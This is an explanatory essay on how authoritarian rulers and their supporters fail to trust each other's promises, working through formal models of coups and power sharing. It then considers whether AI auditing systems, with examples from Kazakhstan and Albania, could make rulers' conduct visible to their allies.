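# AI systems as commitment devices between rulers and their supporters

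## Why rulers and their supporters cannot trust each other's promises

An authoritarian ruler governs through other people. Generals command the troops, officials collect taxes and run ministries, party notables control the provinces, and financiers supply money. Political scientists call this group the ruling coalition. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) defines it as the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, for example, he relied on a coalition his father had assembled from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

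The ruler gives his supporters money, offices and some influence over policy in return for their help. This power-sharing bargain consists mostly of promises about the future. For example, a general puts down a revolt today and expects his reward next year. Both sides would often be better off if they could rely on such promises. But they face a commitment problem, because each side may later gain by breaking its word and no higher authority can prevent it.

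AI systems might supply some of the missing enforcement by exposing or punishing broken promises. They might also become able to do the supporters' work, which would give the ruler less reason to promise them anything.

### Two promises, both weak

A ruler needs many active helpers to win power but can often manage with fewer once he has beaten his rivals. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats this as a central difficulty of politics. An established ruler is tempted to ignore what he owes the people who put him in power. If they foresee this, they will not fight for him, so his freedom to cheat hurts him too.

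In Myerson's model, a leader must fight off a series of challengers with the help of captains, each of whom wants a steady income in exchange for the risk. If the leader deals with each captain privately, a cheated captain can withdraw his own help but cannot alert the others, so the leader can credibly promise to pay only a limited number of captains. Myerson proves that the leader would always do better with more captains than this.

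Supporters promise loyalty in return, but their promise is no more reliable than the ruler's. A general is useful to a ruler because he commands troops, but he can also use them against the ruler. *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (Paine 2020) describes how this forces a ruler to choose whether to bring a faction into the government, where it would gain the ability to overthrow him in a quick strike. In Chad, for example, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, which also agreed to merge their forces. Before the merger took place, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won (Paine 2024, *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*).

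Naming an heir raises the same difficulty. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, point out that a successor may have great power over what happens to the autocrat after he leaves office, so the heir's loyalty is very important. Yet a regime without an heir is also unstable. The ageing leaders of Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Zimbabwe, among others, for years put off handing any power to a designated successor, and their succession plans failed.

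*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) models both halves of the problem in one short game. A potential rival first chooses whether to build a conspiracy (contacts in the army, recruits, weapons) or work within the regime. The ruler then decides whether to grant him a concession worth *t*. Finally, the rival decides whether to rebel. The value of holding office, now and in the future, is *O*.

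If the rival has stayed loyal, he cannot overthrow the ruler. The ruler keeps *O* − *t* if he pays the rival and *O* if he doesn't, so he doesn't pay. The rival gets nothing for his loyalty, which gives him a reason to stop being loyal.

If the rival has built a conspiracy, he already controls some fraction *f* of what the office yields. A rebellion would succeed with probability *v* and cost him a further *r*. He gains by rebelling whenever *vO* − *r* is larger than *fO*. The concession *t* appears nowhere in that comparison, because he pockets it either way. To take invented numbers, suppose office is worth 100, the conspirator holds a fifth of it, and a rebellion would succeed half the time at a cost of 15. Rebelling is then worth 35 to him and sitting still is worth 20. A gift of 10 changes this to 45 against 30, and he still rebels. The ruler has no reason to pay weak supporters, and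 a gift cannot buy off a rival who is strong enough. (The game has only one round of payments. Most of the possible remedies depend on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly.)

Supporters cannot rely on one another either. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, illustrate this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group that outweighs the rest of the coalition can eliminate them and divide the spoils. If four men have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker men have a combined power of 12 and remove the strongest. Any two of the survivors could then remove the third, but the stronger of the two would next eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. This threat keeps the three together without a binding promise. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to Lavrentii Beria, whom the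 other members of the Soviet Politburo eliminated after Stalin's death.

### Why a court or constitution cannot settle it

Businesses with this kind of problem sign a contract and, if necessary, sue. Svolik names two features of dictatorship that prevent this. No independent authority has the power to enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and their repressive agents, and any dispute can ultimately be settled by violence. Writing a constitution does not by itself change either feature. Magaloni argues that courts and legislatures will end up serving the interests of whoever appoints their members.

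A stronger court could make an unwilling ruler pay his general only if it could defeat the ruler, which ultimately requires control over soldiers or money. Its judges would then hold the power that the ruler and the general were bargaining over, and both men would need a reason to trust the judges. Egorov and Sonin describe a similar worry among the oligarchs of countries moving from socialism to the market. The oligarchs would all gain from a leader able to restrain their fights over property, but they prefer a weak leader because a strong one might take the property himself.

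This argument has limits. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) note in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that courts in clearly authoritarian states sometimes rule against the executive, and that a ruler who ignores them loses investment and legitimacy. Courts had even more force in the US South from the 1890s to the 1960s, where one-party state governments could not risk defying the Supreme Court even when it struck down their whites-only primaries in 1944. But a national ruler has no federal constitution above him, as those governments did, so how much a domestic court can restrain him depends on how much he minds losing investment and legitimacy.

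### How authoritarian leaders lose office

Rulers have good reason to fear the people around them. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of the leaders.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
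| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His count therefore includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the 1966 ouster of Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah by officers. Coups are still the most common kind of removal if one leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year.

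The 68 percent is a share of irregular exits only. According to Svolik's wider figures, as reported by Gehlbach and colleagues, about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. Multiplying 68 percent by two-thirds suggests that insiders removed somewhat under half of all departing leaders, though this estimate is rough because the two sets of categories may not match exactly.

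The figures show who removed these rulers, but not why. Some of the 205 may have cheated their allies, and others may have kept every promise and fallen to an ambitious subordinate. The table also leaves out the ministers and generals whom rulers dismissed, jailed or killed. Meng's *Accessing the State* describes how Mobutu Sese Seko, the long-time ruler of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, routinely purged his elites. A long reign without a coup can mean that both sides kept the bargain, or that the supporters lost the power to remove the ruler. In Svolik's account, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all became too powerful for their allies to remove. Stalin's rule ended with a stroke, Saddam's with a foreign occupation and Qaddafi's with a popular uprising.

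### The devices regimes already use

A commitment device is an arrangement, made in advance, that prevents someone from breaking a promise or penalizes them for breaking it, in a way the other side can see. A tenant's deposit is an everyday example. The landlord more readily believes the tenant's promise not to wreck the flat because the tenant will lose money if he does. The landlord must in turn promise to return the deposit, and the tenant accepts that promise because he could go to court. A ruler and his generals have no such court to enforce their promises to each other, so they need devices that work without one.

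Meng and colleagues use the term "power sharing" only for deals that both divide the spoils and shift power, so that the ruler would suffer consequences for breaking them. By this definition, the public-sector jobs that Saudi Arabia offers its citizens in return for political quiet are purely a transfer, because the recipients gain no way to defend those jobs.

The simplest device in Myerson's account is a court in the older sense, a place where the ruler's main supporters regularly meet. If the ruler cheats one of them, the others find out, and they can all withdraw their support together. Even an unexplained absence can make the others suspect he has cheated someone. Politburos and ruling councils can serve the same purpose, with formal rules about who attends and who decides.

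Ruling parties keep supporters loyal by giving them reason to expect future rewards. In Magaloni's theory, the ruler hands control over appointments to the party. Loyal members then have a fair chance of getting a post and later a better one, so they gain more by waiting than by plotting. The ruler can still purge people, but if he does it too often, nobody will believe that loyalty will be rewarded. Magaloni's main case is Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party. Its founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, won over the other revolutionary warlords in 1929 by ruling out presidential re-election, including his own. Presidents then changed every six years, which gave ambitious men a reason to wait their turn.

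Mexico is not typical. Meng reports that almost half of the ruling parties in regimes that scholars code as dominant-party between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. Mobutu's ruling party served mainly to glorify him. Parties that existed before the regime took power tend to be more independent than those a sitting president creates.

A legislature can bind a ruler if it controls something he needs. After 1688 the English Crown could not finance its government without Parliament, which voted one-year budgets and controlled military funding. Most authoritarian legislatures have no comparable power. Meng and colleagues describe the result as a Catch-22 in which a ruler cannot make a believable promise through a weak institution because he can easily shut it down or fill it with his own people. In Sudan in 2019 the military promised elections within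 39 months, and no institution was strong enough to make it keep that promise.

Where institutions are weak, rulers can share control of armed force, usually by letting someone else run the defence ministry. The minister deals directly with senior officers, so he can credibly threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. This threat makes the ruler's promises to him believable but also makes him dangerous, as Chad's government found. Meng and colleagues call the added danger the threat-enhancing effect, and they regard the net effect of sharing power on a ruler's survival as ambiguous.

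Most authoritarian regimes have these offices and bodies. In the averages Meng and colleagues give for the periods before and after the end of the Cold War, about 68 percent had a ruling party, 78 to 92 percent had a legislature, and 66 to 78 percent had a defence minister other than the ruler. Their presence is therefore little evidence of whether a particular ruler is bound. Meng argues that posts and institutions constrain a ruler only when they change who could remove him.

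A shared history of fighting may also help, though a ruler who lacks one cannot go back and acquire it. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by rebels broke down less often than other authoritarian regimes and suffered fewer coups. The rebel regimes also appointed defence ministers more often, typically from the high ranks of the rebellion. Meng and Paine argue that rebel leaders had to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and that years of doing so made later deals between them credible. This is plausible, but these regimes also replaced the old state army with their own, which might account for some of their stability.

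### Where AI could enter

AI could in principle work in the same ways as these older devices, though for now this is speculation. A council is useful because its members learn how the ruler treats their colleagues. AI systems could give supporters similar information by auditing his payments and appointments, and could alert the ruler to signs of a plot by monitoring his supporters. Punishing a ruler also takes courage, since each supporter has to act when the moment comes and trust the others to do the same. An AI system could instead retaliate automatically, without waiting for anyone's decision.

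AI could also change who holds power. A defence ministry binds the ruler by giving a potential rival control of troops, whereas an AI system with custody of weapons, money or appointments would keep them out of both sides' control. That might answer the objection to a court strong enough to defeat the ruler, provided that the people who maintain the system do not gain the power the judges would have had.

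The last possibility is that the ruler stops needing his supporters. In Myerson's model, captains can punish a leader who cheats them only because he will need them in the next battle. If AI systems could fight that battle for him, he would lose nothing if the captains withdrew their support.

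## How the threat of rebellion keeps a ruler to his word

No court can enforce a ruler's promises, so his supporters can punish him for breaking one only by withdrawing their help or replacing him. In Boix and Svolik's mathematical model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, a ruler keeps his word if he cares enough about the future and if a rebellion by cheated allies is likely enough to overthrow him.

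### The terms of the bargain

Suppose all the political power in a country adds up to 1. The ruler holds a share λ, and local notables hold the rest, though none of them has much national influence alone. Governing requires a share κ, which is more than half. A ruler with less than κ must recruit allies from the notables, and he recruits no more than he needs, so his allies' combined power is μ = κ − λ.

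The ruler promises his supporters β for every unit of power they bring, or μβ in total. These rewards come from the benefits of ruling, such as revenue, appointments and favourable policies. In good times, which occur with probability π, the benefits are worth 1. In a crisis they are worth nothing, so even an honest ruler gives his supporters nothing.

Only the ruler knows how much money came in. An ally who is not paid cannot tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler is lying, so the allies consider joining a challenger whenever they do not receive β.

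In an invented example, the ruler holds a fifth of all power (λ = 0.2) and needs three-fifths (κ = 0.6), so his allies must supply the missing μ = 0.4. Four years in five are good (π = 0.8). With β = 1, he owes his allies 0.4 in a good year and keeps 0.6.

### How an ally decides whether to rebel

A challenger also needs κ to govern. The notables outside the ruler's coalition hold 1 − κ, so the challenger must win over allies who hold the remaining κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1. As a fraction of the ruler's coalition, this is

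ρ* = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ).

In the example, outsiders hold 0.4 and the challenger needs 0.6. He must attract 0.2 from a coalition of 0.4, so ρ* = 0.5 and half of the allies have to defect. (This counts every outsider as a supporter of the challenger, which is generous to him.)

An ally's payoff depends on whether he rebels and whether enough of the others do. In the table below, *b* is what the ruler pays him, which is β if the ruler keeps his promise and 0 if he doesn't. The challenger's offer is θ, and *r* is the punishment for taking part in a failed rebellion.

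| | Rebellion succeeds | Rebellion fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally joins the challenger | θ | θ − *r* |
| Ally stays with the ruler | 0 | *b* |

A failed rebel still gets something from the challenger because he might, for example, become second-in-command of a movement in exile.

If all the allies knew exactly what the challenger was offering, the model would often give no clear prediction. For a wide range of offers, each ally would want to rebel if he expected enough others to rebel, and to stay loyal otherwise. Boix and Svolik remove this ambiguity by accounting for the fact that plots are secret. Each ally hears about the offer privately, forms a slightly different impression of its value, and rebels if that impression is above some cutoff *s*\*.

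Consider an ally whose impression falls exactly at the cutoff. He doesn't know whether the others have heard better or worse things than he has. For all he knows, the proportion about to rebel could be anything from none to all, with every proportion equally likely, so the chance that too few will rebel is simply ρ\*. He can expect ρ\**b* if he stays loyal and *s*\* − ρ\**r* if he rebels. At the cutoff these must be equal, which gives

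*s*\* = ρ\*(*r* + *b*).

Generous pay and harsh punishment both raise the cutoff, so a ruler can partly substitute one for the other.

Suppose the ruler has paid nothing and the punishment is *r* = 1. The cutoff is then 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 0.5. If the allies' impressions of the challenger's offer are almost exactly right, nearly all of them rebel when the true offer is above 0.5 and hardly any do when it is below. The ruler doesn't know what the offer will be. If every value from 0 to 2 is equally likely, three-quarters of the range lies above the cutoff, so a rebellion would succeed with probability φ = 0.75.

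In Myerson's model, captains can abandon a leader who cheats because meeting at court lets each expect the others to do so too. Boix and Svolik disagree. They argue that when the stakes are this high, shared expectations matter less than how much power each side holds and what it stands to gain or lose.

### How patient the ruler must be

In a good year the ruler can save μβ by pretending there is a crisis, at the risk of losing office. How much this risk bothers him depends on his discount factor δ, which is the value he puts today on one unit of benefit next year. A ruler with a δ near 1 cares about next year almost as much as this one.

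Let *V* be the value, at the start of a year, of being a ruler who keeps his promises. In a good year he gets 1 − μβ + δ*V* if he pays his allies. If he cheats, he keeps the whole 1 but survives only with probability 1 − φ, so he gets 1 + (1 − φ)δ*V*. He does better by paying if

φδ*V* ≥ μβ.

The left side is what he can expect to lose through a rebellion, and the right side is what he saves by cheating. *V* must allow for crises as well, because his allies then go unpaid and may rebel even though he has been honest:

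*V* = π(1 − μβ + δ*V*) + (1 − π)(1 − φ)δ*V*.

Solving this for *V* and substituting the result into the previous condition gives

δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + φ(π − μβ)].

In the example, the right side is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.75 × 0.4), or about 0.57. The ruler will keep his promise if he values next year's benefits at least 57 percent as much as this year's. At exactly that level of patience, *V* is about 0.93, and by cheating he would lose 0.75 × 0.57 × 0.93, or about 0.4, the same amount he would gain.

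The next table changes one number at a time. Its last column gives the yearly chance, (1 − π)φ, that a ruler who never cheats will fall anyway.

| Change to the example | φ | Minimum δ | Yearly risk to an honest ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.75 | 0.57 | 15% |
| Punishment twice as harsh (*r* = 2) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 10% |
| Fewer good years (π = 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 30% |
| Half the pay (β = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.31 | 15% |

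Harsher punishment makes the ruler safer but his promises less believable. Lower pay makes his promises easier to keep, because he gains less by breaking them. But the model takes β as given, and a real general might refuse to serve for half the money.

An honest ruler who faces a 15 percent risk of being overthrown each year has about a one in five chance of lasting ten years. His allies have reason to rebel after some crises, because a ruler whose allies forgave every crisis would claim to have one every year. They could avoid rebelling against an honest ruler if they could see the revenue for themselves.

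A ruler who isn't patient enough cheats every year, and his allies stay only until a challenger makes them a better offer. The model therefore predicts frequent changes of leader where power-sharing fails. Boix and Svolik point to Mexico, which had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. This fits the prediction, but Mexico also fought several wars in those decades, which may explain some of the turnover.

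### Escaping the threat in small steps

This calculation assumes the ruler's share of power is fixed. A real ruler can try to increase it by promoting officers loyal to him personally or by building up his own guard, and a large enough increase would leave his allies with no believable threat of rebellion. They must therefore deter him from taking more power as well as from withholding money.

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a ruler who uses his position to gain power at the expense of the ruling coalition, which threatens a coup to stop him. As Gehlbach and colleagues summarise it, he can do this because his allies see his actions imperfectly and he cannot commit to stopping. A coup is dangerous, so his allies will hesitate to launch one over a single appointment that may be innocent. If he moves in small steps, he may never give them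 clear enough grounds to act.

Some rulers fall while attempting this. Others gain so much power that a coup is no longer a credible threat. Svolik calls their regimes established dictatorships, and calls those in which the allies can still remove the ruler contested dictatorships. The distinction helps explain why some dictators stay in power much longer than others.

*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) applies this account to Stalin, who began as a fairly obscure member of the Soviet leadership and gradually defeated his rivals. Boix and Svolik argue that by the end of the purges of 1936–38, Stalin's allies could no longer unseat him. The Politburo's formal rules stayed much the same, but Stalin now made the important decisions with four to eight favoured colleagues, often late at night and without records.

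Boix and Svolik argue that the balance of power caused this change, and they cite some evidence from periods when the balance shifted back. Stalin's associates regained some autonomy during the Second World War, and he attacked them as soon as the war ended. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was in poor health and often away from Moscow, his associates met without him about 40 times a year and set up committees with clear membership rules and agendas. This is only one regime, but the same people behaved quite differently when Stalin had less control.

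Allies do sometimes act on suspicion. In 1957 several Politburo members feared that Nikita Khrushchev's increasingly unilateral decisions meant he was preparing to get rid of them, so they tried, unsuccessfully, to remove him first. Secrecy also cannot explain every successful power grab, because other insiders usually notice when a ruler arrests a general. Some rulers must have succeeded by acting when their allies could not respond.

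### Limits on power that enforce themselves

Even when nothing is hidden, a ruler has no obvious reason to stop accumulating power. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) studies why he might, using a model in which a ruler and an opposition can fight over the spoils of government. The ruler's power is his probability of winning. The opposition only sometimes has an opportunity to fight, and these opportunities are rarer when the ruler is stronger. When the opposition cannot fight, the ruler may get a chance to increase his power, up to a physical limit that depends on factors such as geography and military technology.

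If the opposition expects the ruler to grow stronger, it has a reason to fight now. To keep the peace, he must offer it a share of the spoils, plus extra to compensate for the power it is about to lose. If the total is more than he has, they fight. A ruler in this position would like to promise to stay weak enough to avoid a war.

Luo shows that a ruler's promise to limit his power can hold when the physical limit on that power is neither very high nor very low. Both sides treat some level below the physical limit as the most power he may have. If he exceeds it, the opposition expects him to take everything he can. He then cannot offer the opposition enough to keep the peace, and it fights at its next opportunity. Because he foresees this, he stops at the agreed level. If the physical limit is higher, he prefers to take all the power available and fight later. If it is extremely high, he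 can become so strong that the opposition accepts very little, and there is peace without power sharing.

A slightly higher physical limit can sometimes make a tighter agreement possible, because the opposition is more willing to fight over a small violation when it could lead to a much stronger ruler. This makes the opposition's threat to rebel more believable.

These agreements are fragile, though. Unless the physical limit is quite low, mutual suspicion can also lead to war in the same circumstances. An opposition that suspects the ruler of wanting everything will fight when it can, and a ruler who expects a fight should gather as much power as possible beforehand. Talking can prevent this, but it also lets the ruler cheat by exceeding the agreed level and then proposing a higher one. The opposition would rather accept than go to war, so its original threat was empty. Luo proves that when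 the two sides can always renegotiate like this, only the loosest agreement survives. A stricter one would survive only if something stopped the opposition from forgiving him.

### Whether cheated allies really act

Boix and Svolik assume that the ruler cheats all his allies at once, which gives them a common grievance. As in Myerson's model, he could instead cheat one and pay the rest. Gehlbach and colleagues analyse a simple case with two notables, each of whom sees only his own pay. Suppose that office is worth 100 to the ruler and that he owes each notable 20. Paying both leaves him with 60. Cheating one saves him 20 but loses him that man's help. If he still has a 90 percent chance of surviving with one helper, cheating is worth 90 − 20 = 70 to him, so he cheats. He pays both only if that chance is 80 percent or less.

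Even allies who know about the cheating may leave it to others to resist. Every insider is safer under a restrained ruler, including those who did nothing to restrain him, while those who resist risk prison or exile. If only one man is strong enough to stop the ruler, he has to do it himself, but if ten are, each may wait for the other nine. A large coalition of strong members could therefore put up less resistance than a smaller and somewhat weaker one. This might help explain how Suharto turned the Indonesian army from a partner into an instrument of the presidency, or how Vladimir Putin neutralised the oligarchs, security officials and Yeltsin-era technocrats who were powerful when he took office.

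The record of coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 is consistent with this argument. Where the ruling party is strong, military officers try less often to replace the leader while keeping the regime, and the same is true of party officials where the army is strong. In a statistical analysis of 2,515 country-years, the estimated chance of at least one such attempt by the military drops from more than half to almost zero as the party goes from very weak to strong.

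Armies that rely on armoured vehicles provide a further test. They are poorly suited to a quick strike in a capital city, so party officials have less reason to expect the officers to act for them. These officials do attempt more coups. An increase of one standard deviation in the army's mechanisation is associated with a 12 percent higher likelihood of a party-led attempt.

The reason for these patterns is less certain. Party officials may hold back because they fear that the generals would side with the ruler, rather than because they expect the generals to remove him. A strong party may also make the ruler behave better, which would give officers less reason to rebel. The analysis is meant to separate contented elites from passive ones, but nobody can observe contentment directly.

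In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler's allies are so numerous that no single one affects the outcome, but they don't free-ride because the challenger rewards only those who join him. An ally who stays with a ruler who then falls gets nothing. The two arguments therefore differ mainly over who benefits from resistance. A coup that gives ministries to the plotters offers each of them a private reason to take part. Blocking a decree protects every insider equally, so each is more tempted to wait for others to act.

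Once in office, the challenger may break his promise to reward the plotters. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with selectorate theory, an account by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues of how leaders buy support. If a new ruler needs 50 supporters and can choose them afresh from 500 eligible people, a defector has a one in ten chance of keeping his place. He will therefore defect only for an offer ten times his present pay. If such doubts only halved the value of every offer in the running example, φ would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 and the minimum δ would rise from 0.57 to 0.67.

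A little free-riding does less damage than this. If a quarter of the allies never rebel, two-thirds of the others must rebel for a rebellion to succeed. φ then falls to 0.67, and the minimum δ rises only to 0.60. But if more than half of the allies never rebel, no rebellion can succeed, and even a very patient ruler has no reason to pay.

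## AI that shows supporters what the ruler is doing

In Boix and Svolik's model, allies can overthrow an honest ruler during a real crisis because they cannot check whether the treasury is empty. Councils and finance committees already check some of this, and an AI system might check more, since it could read every payment and order instead of a sample. The nearest real examples, in Kazakhstan and Albania, do much less than that.

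### From ledgers to a finding

Suppose a ruler has promised his generals and ministers a fixed share of state revenue and a say in senior appointments. An AI auditor would need the revenue accounts to calculate their share, and government contracts because a ruler can pay himself through an overpriced contract with a relative. It would need appointment records because, as Myerson points out, a leader who could always recruit new supporters freely would have no reason to pay the old ones. Finally, the auditor would need orders to security units to check whether the ruler's personal guard was growing.

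The system would compare these records with one another and with outside sources. For example, oil income should roughly match tanker departures and world prices, and a battalion's payroll should match its rations. The system would then calculate what the ruler owed each supporter and what he paid. It could also look for slow changes that a busy minister might miss, such as forty promotions of men from the ruler's home district over three years.

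The system could read secret files and tell supporters only a short finding, such as that revenue really did fall by 30 percent, without showing them the files. A human committee can't do this as easily, because its members remember what they read. This would matter to a ruler because the full records would show plotters which officers he had passed over, where his guard was stationed and how much money his successor would control.

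Supporters would accept lower payments for a year if the finding confirmed a crisis. If it showed that the ruler had the money and kept it, they would consider a challenger's offer, as unpaid allies do in the model.

### What visible revenue is worth

Once the allies can see the revenue, a ruler risks a rebellion only when he cheats. The value *V* of being an honest ruler no longer includes the danger of falling in a crisis:

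*V* = π(1 − μβ) + δ*V*, so *V* = π(1 − μβ)/(1 − δ).

The condition for keeping his promise is still φδ*V* ≥ μβ, and substituting the new *V* gives

δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)].

In the running example (μβ = 0.4, π = 0.8, φ = 0.75), the minimum δ is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.36), or about 0.53, compared with 0.57 when revenue is hidden. It is lower because office is worth more to an honest ruler when supporters can see revenue, so he has more to lose by cheating.

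| Version of the example | Minimum δ, revenue hidden | Minimum δ, revenue visible | Yearly risk to an honest ruler, revenue hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.57 | 0.53 | 15% |
| Punishment twice as harsh | 0.67 | 0.63 | 10% |
| Fewer good years (π = 0.6) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Half the pay | 0.31 | 0.29 | 15% |

With visible revenue, the risk in the last column falls to zero in every row. This is the larger benefit. The ruler's promises become only slightly more believable, except where crises are common, but he no longer faces a 15 percent chance each year of losing office over an honest report of bad times. (Real rulers would still face plots that have nothing to do with doubts about revenue.)

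Boix and Svolik also find that dictators who govern through institutions such as legislatures last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. One would expect this if their allies could tell a real crisis from an invented one. But legislatures and parties also provide careers and bring potential rivals together, so this is weak evidence for the value of visibility alone.

### Telling everyone at once

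A private report to each supporter might change very little. In the running example, half of the allies must defect for a rebellion to succeed. A general who receives proof of theft at home doesn't know whether the other generals have it too or, if they do, whether they expect him to act. *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, by Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, makes the same point about mass protest, which depends on what people believe about other people's beliefs. Reading the finding aloud to all the generals in one room would make the breach common knowledge, meaning that each would know about it, know that the others knew, and so on.

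In Myerson's model, members of the court learn that the leader has cheated a captain when the captain complains. A cheated captain loses nothing by complaining, because he has already lost everything the leader was worth to him, while a captain who is still being paid would lose his income by raising a false alarm. So the court can believe its members without an auditor when the victim knows he has been cheated and is free to speak. An AI auditor would add more when the victim cannot see the revenue or is in prison.

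A ruler also gains when his supporters can see what he is doing. In Myerson's numerical example, a leader who deals with each captain privately cannot raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains, because nobody believes he would pay. If his captains meet in a court that can depose him, he can raise a force against a rival with as many as 38. A leader might therefore accept an auditor to help him recruit, especially before he has won power.

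Every supporter should receive the same finding at the same time, along with a list of the other recipients. A fixed schedule would also help, because a missing report would then be a warning. A ruler who controlled delivery could instead send each general a different report. Myerson notes that an established tyrant can stop his courtiers from acting together by making them suspicious of one another, and he gives Ivan the Terrible and Stalin as examples of rulers who abused their own courts.

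Even if all the courtiers see the same report, they may not respond to it in the same way. The others might not care if the ruler cheats someone they regard as an outsider. In that case, an accurate report of the mistreatment would not harm the ruler.

### A ruler who feeds his own auditor

Most of the records the AI would use come from ministries the ruler controls. He could falsify or delete them, or avoid creating them by using cash and spoken orders. Stalin held late-night meetings without minutes, which would have left an auditor few records to check. Outside data can expose a false figure for oil exports, but they are much less useful for detecting a private order to the commander of the guard.

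Boix and Svolik assume that institutions reveal the revenue completely, and they expect similar results if the allies all receive much the same imperfect signal. But deliberate deception is more damaging than ordinary error because it happens when the ruler is cheating. Suppose he can pass off a good year as a crisis one time in five, and his supporters believe whatever the system reports. If he cheats, the chance that a rebellion removes him falls from 0.75 to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which raises the minimum δ in the formula from 0.53 to 0.58.

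That is slightly worse than the 0.57 needed with no auditor at all. The two are equal when the ruler can fool the system one time in six. Above that rate, the auditor still protects an honest ruler from mistaken rebellions, but it also lets some rulers who would otherwise have kept their word cheat. Supporters who realised this would stop believing reports of a crisis and go back to listening to challengers. They would therefore want a way to check the auditor for tampering.

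Kazakhstan's experience shows how much such a system depends on information that other people supply. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, railway and power companies, made an AI system called SKAI a voting member of its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as a tool for transparency that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025).

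The prime minister chairs this board, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page also lists an economic aide to the president. In 2026 the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, told the board that first-quarter revenue had risen by 8 percent and net profit by 93 percent, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Chairs Meeting of the Board of Directors of Samruk-Kazyna JSC*. That November, the authorities detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The National Security Committee's anti-corruption service is running the investigation, according to Smolina's (2026) *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*.

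Zhakupov was supplying the board with its numbers, even though he was one of the people an auditor would need to check. The suspicion against him does not mean that his figures were false. A system that reads a state fund's files for a board under the president's prime minister may help the president catch dishonest managers, but it does not show his allies what he is doing.

Albania is a democracy, but its experiment raises the same problem. In 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a chatbot called Diella as a government minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". The German broadcaster DW reported that the presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The head of the government therefore had authority over the system meant to keep its tenders free of corruption.

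By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, but they had not indicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among those tenders. An IT expert told DW that no public evidence showed Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker, so its record is weak evidence of how well a working AI auditor would perform.

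### Why some autocrats publish figures anyway

A ruler who shows his supporters the accounts also has to consider what would happen if the public saw them. Published figures can help citizens coordinate protests, because everyone learns the bad news together. *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2019) argues that some autocrats accept this danger because it protects them from their own elites. A coup signals weakness, and a public that is ready to mobilise may then overthrow the whole regime, including the plotters.

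Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose the elites get 0.48 if they keep the leader and 0.6 if they oust him, provided the regime survives. With no danger of revolution, they oust him. If he publishes enough to create a 20 percent chance of revolution, and a coup would double that to 40 percent, then keeping him is worth 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384 to the elites and ousting him is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they keep him.

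To test the argument, *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* measures openness by whether 240 economic and social statistics for each country appear in World Bank data from 1980 to 2010. The main analysis covers 89 leaders, 36 of whom lost power in coups. In this analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in openness goes with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk of a coup. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 3 to a 58 percent reduction. With a different classification of regimes, the interval starts at about zero.

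Differences in disclosure between leaders also fit this explanation. Leaders in their first five years, who have more to fear from their elites, publish somewhat more, and personalist dictators publish less. Earlier work by the same researchers found a drawback for rulers, as an increase in openness of the same size is associated with a 38 to 61 percent higher risk of democratisation.

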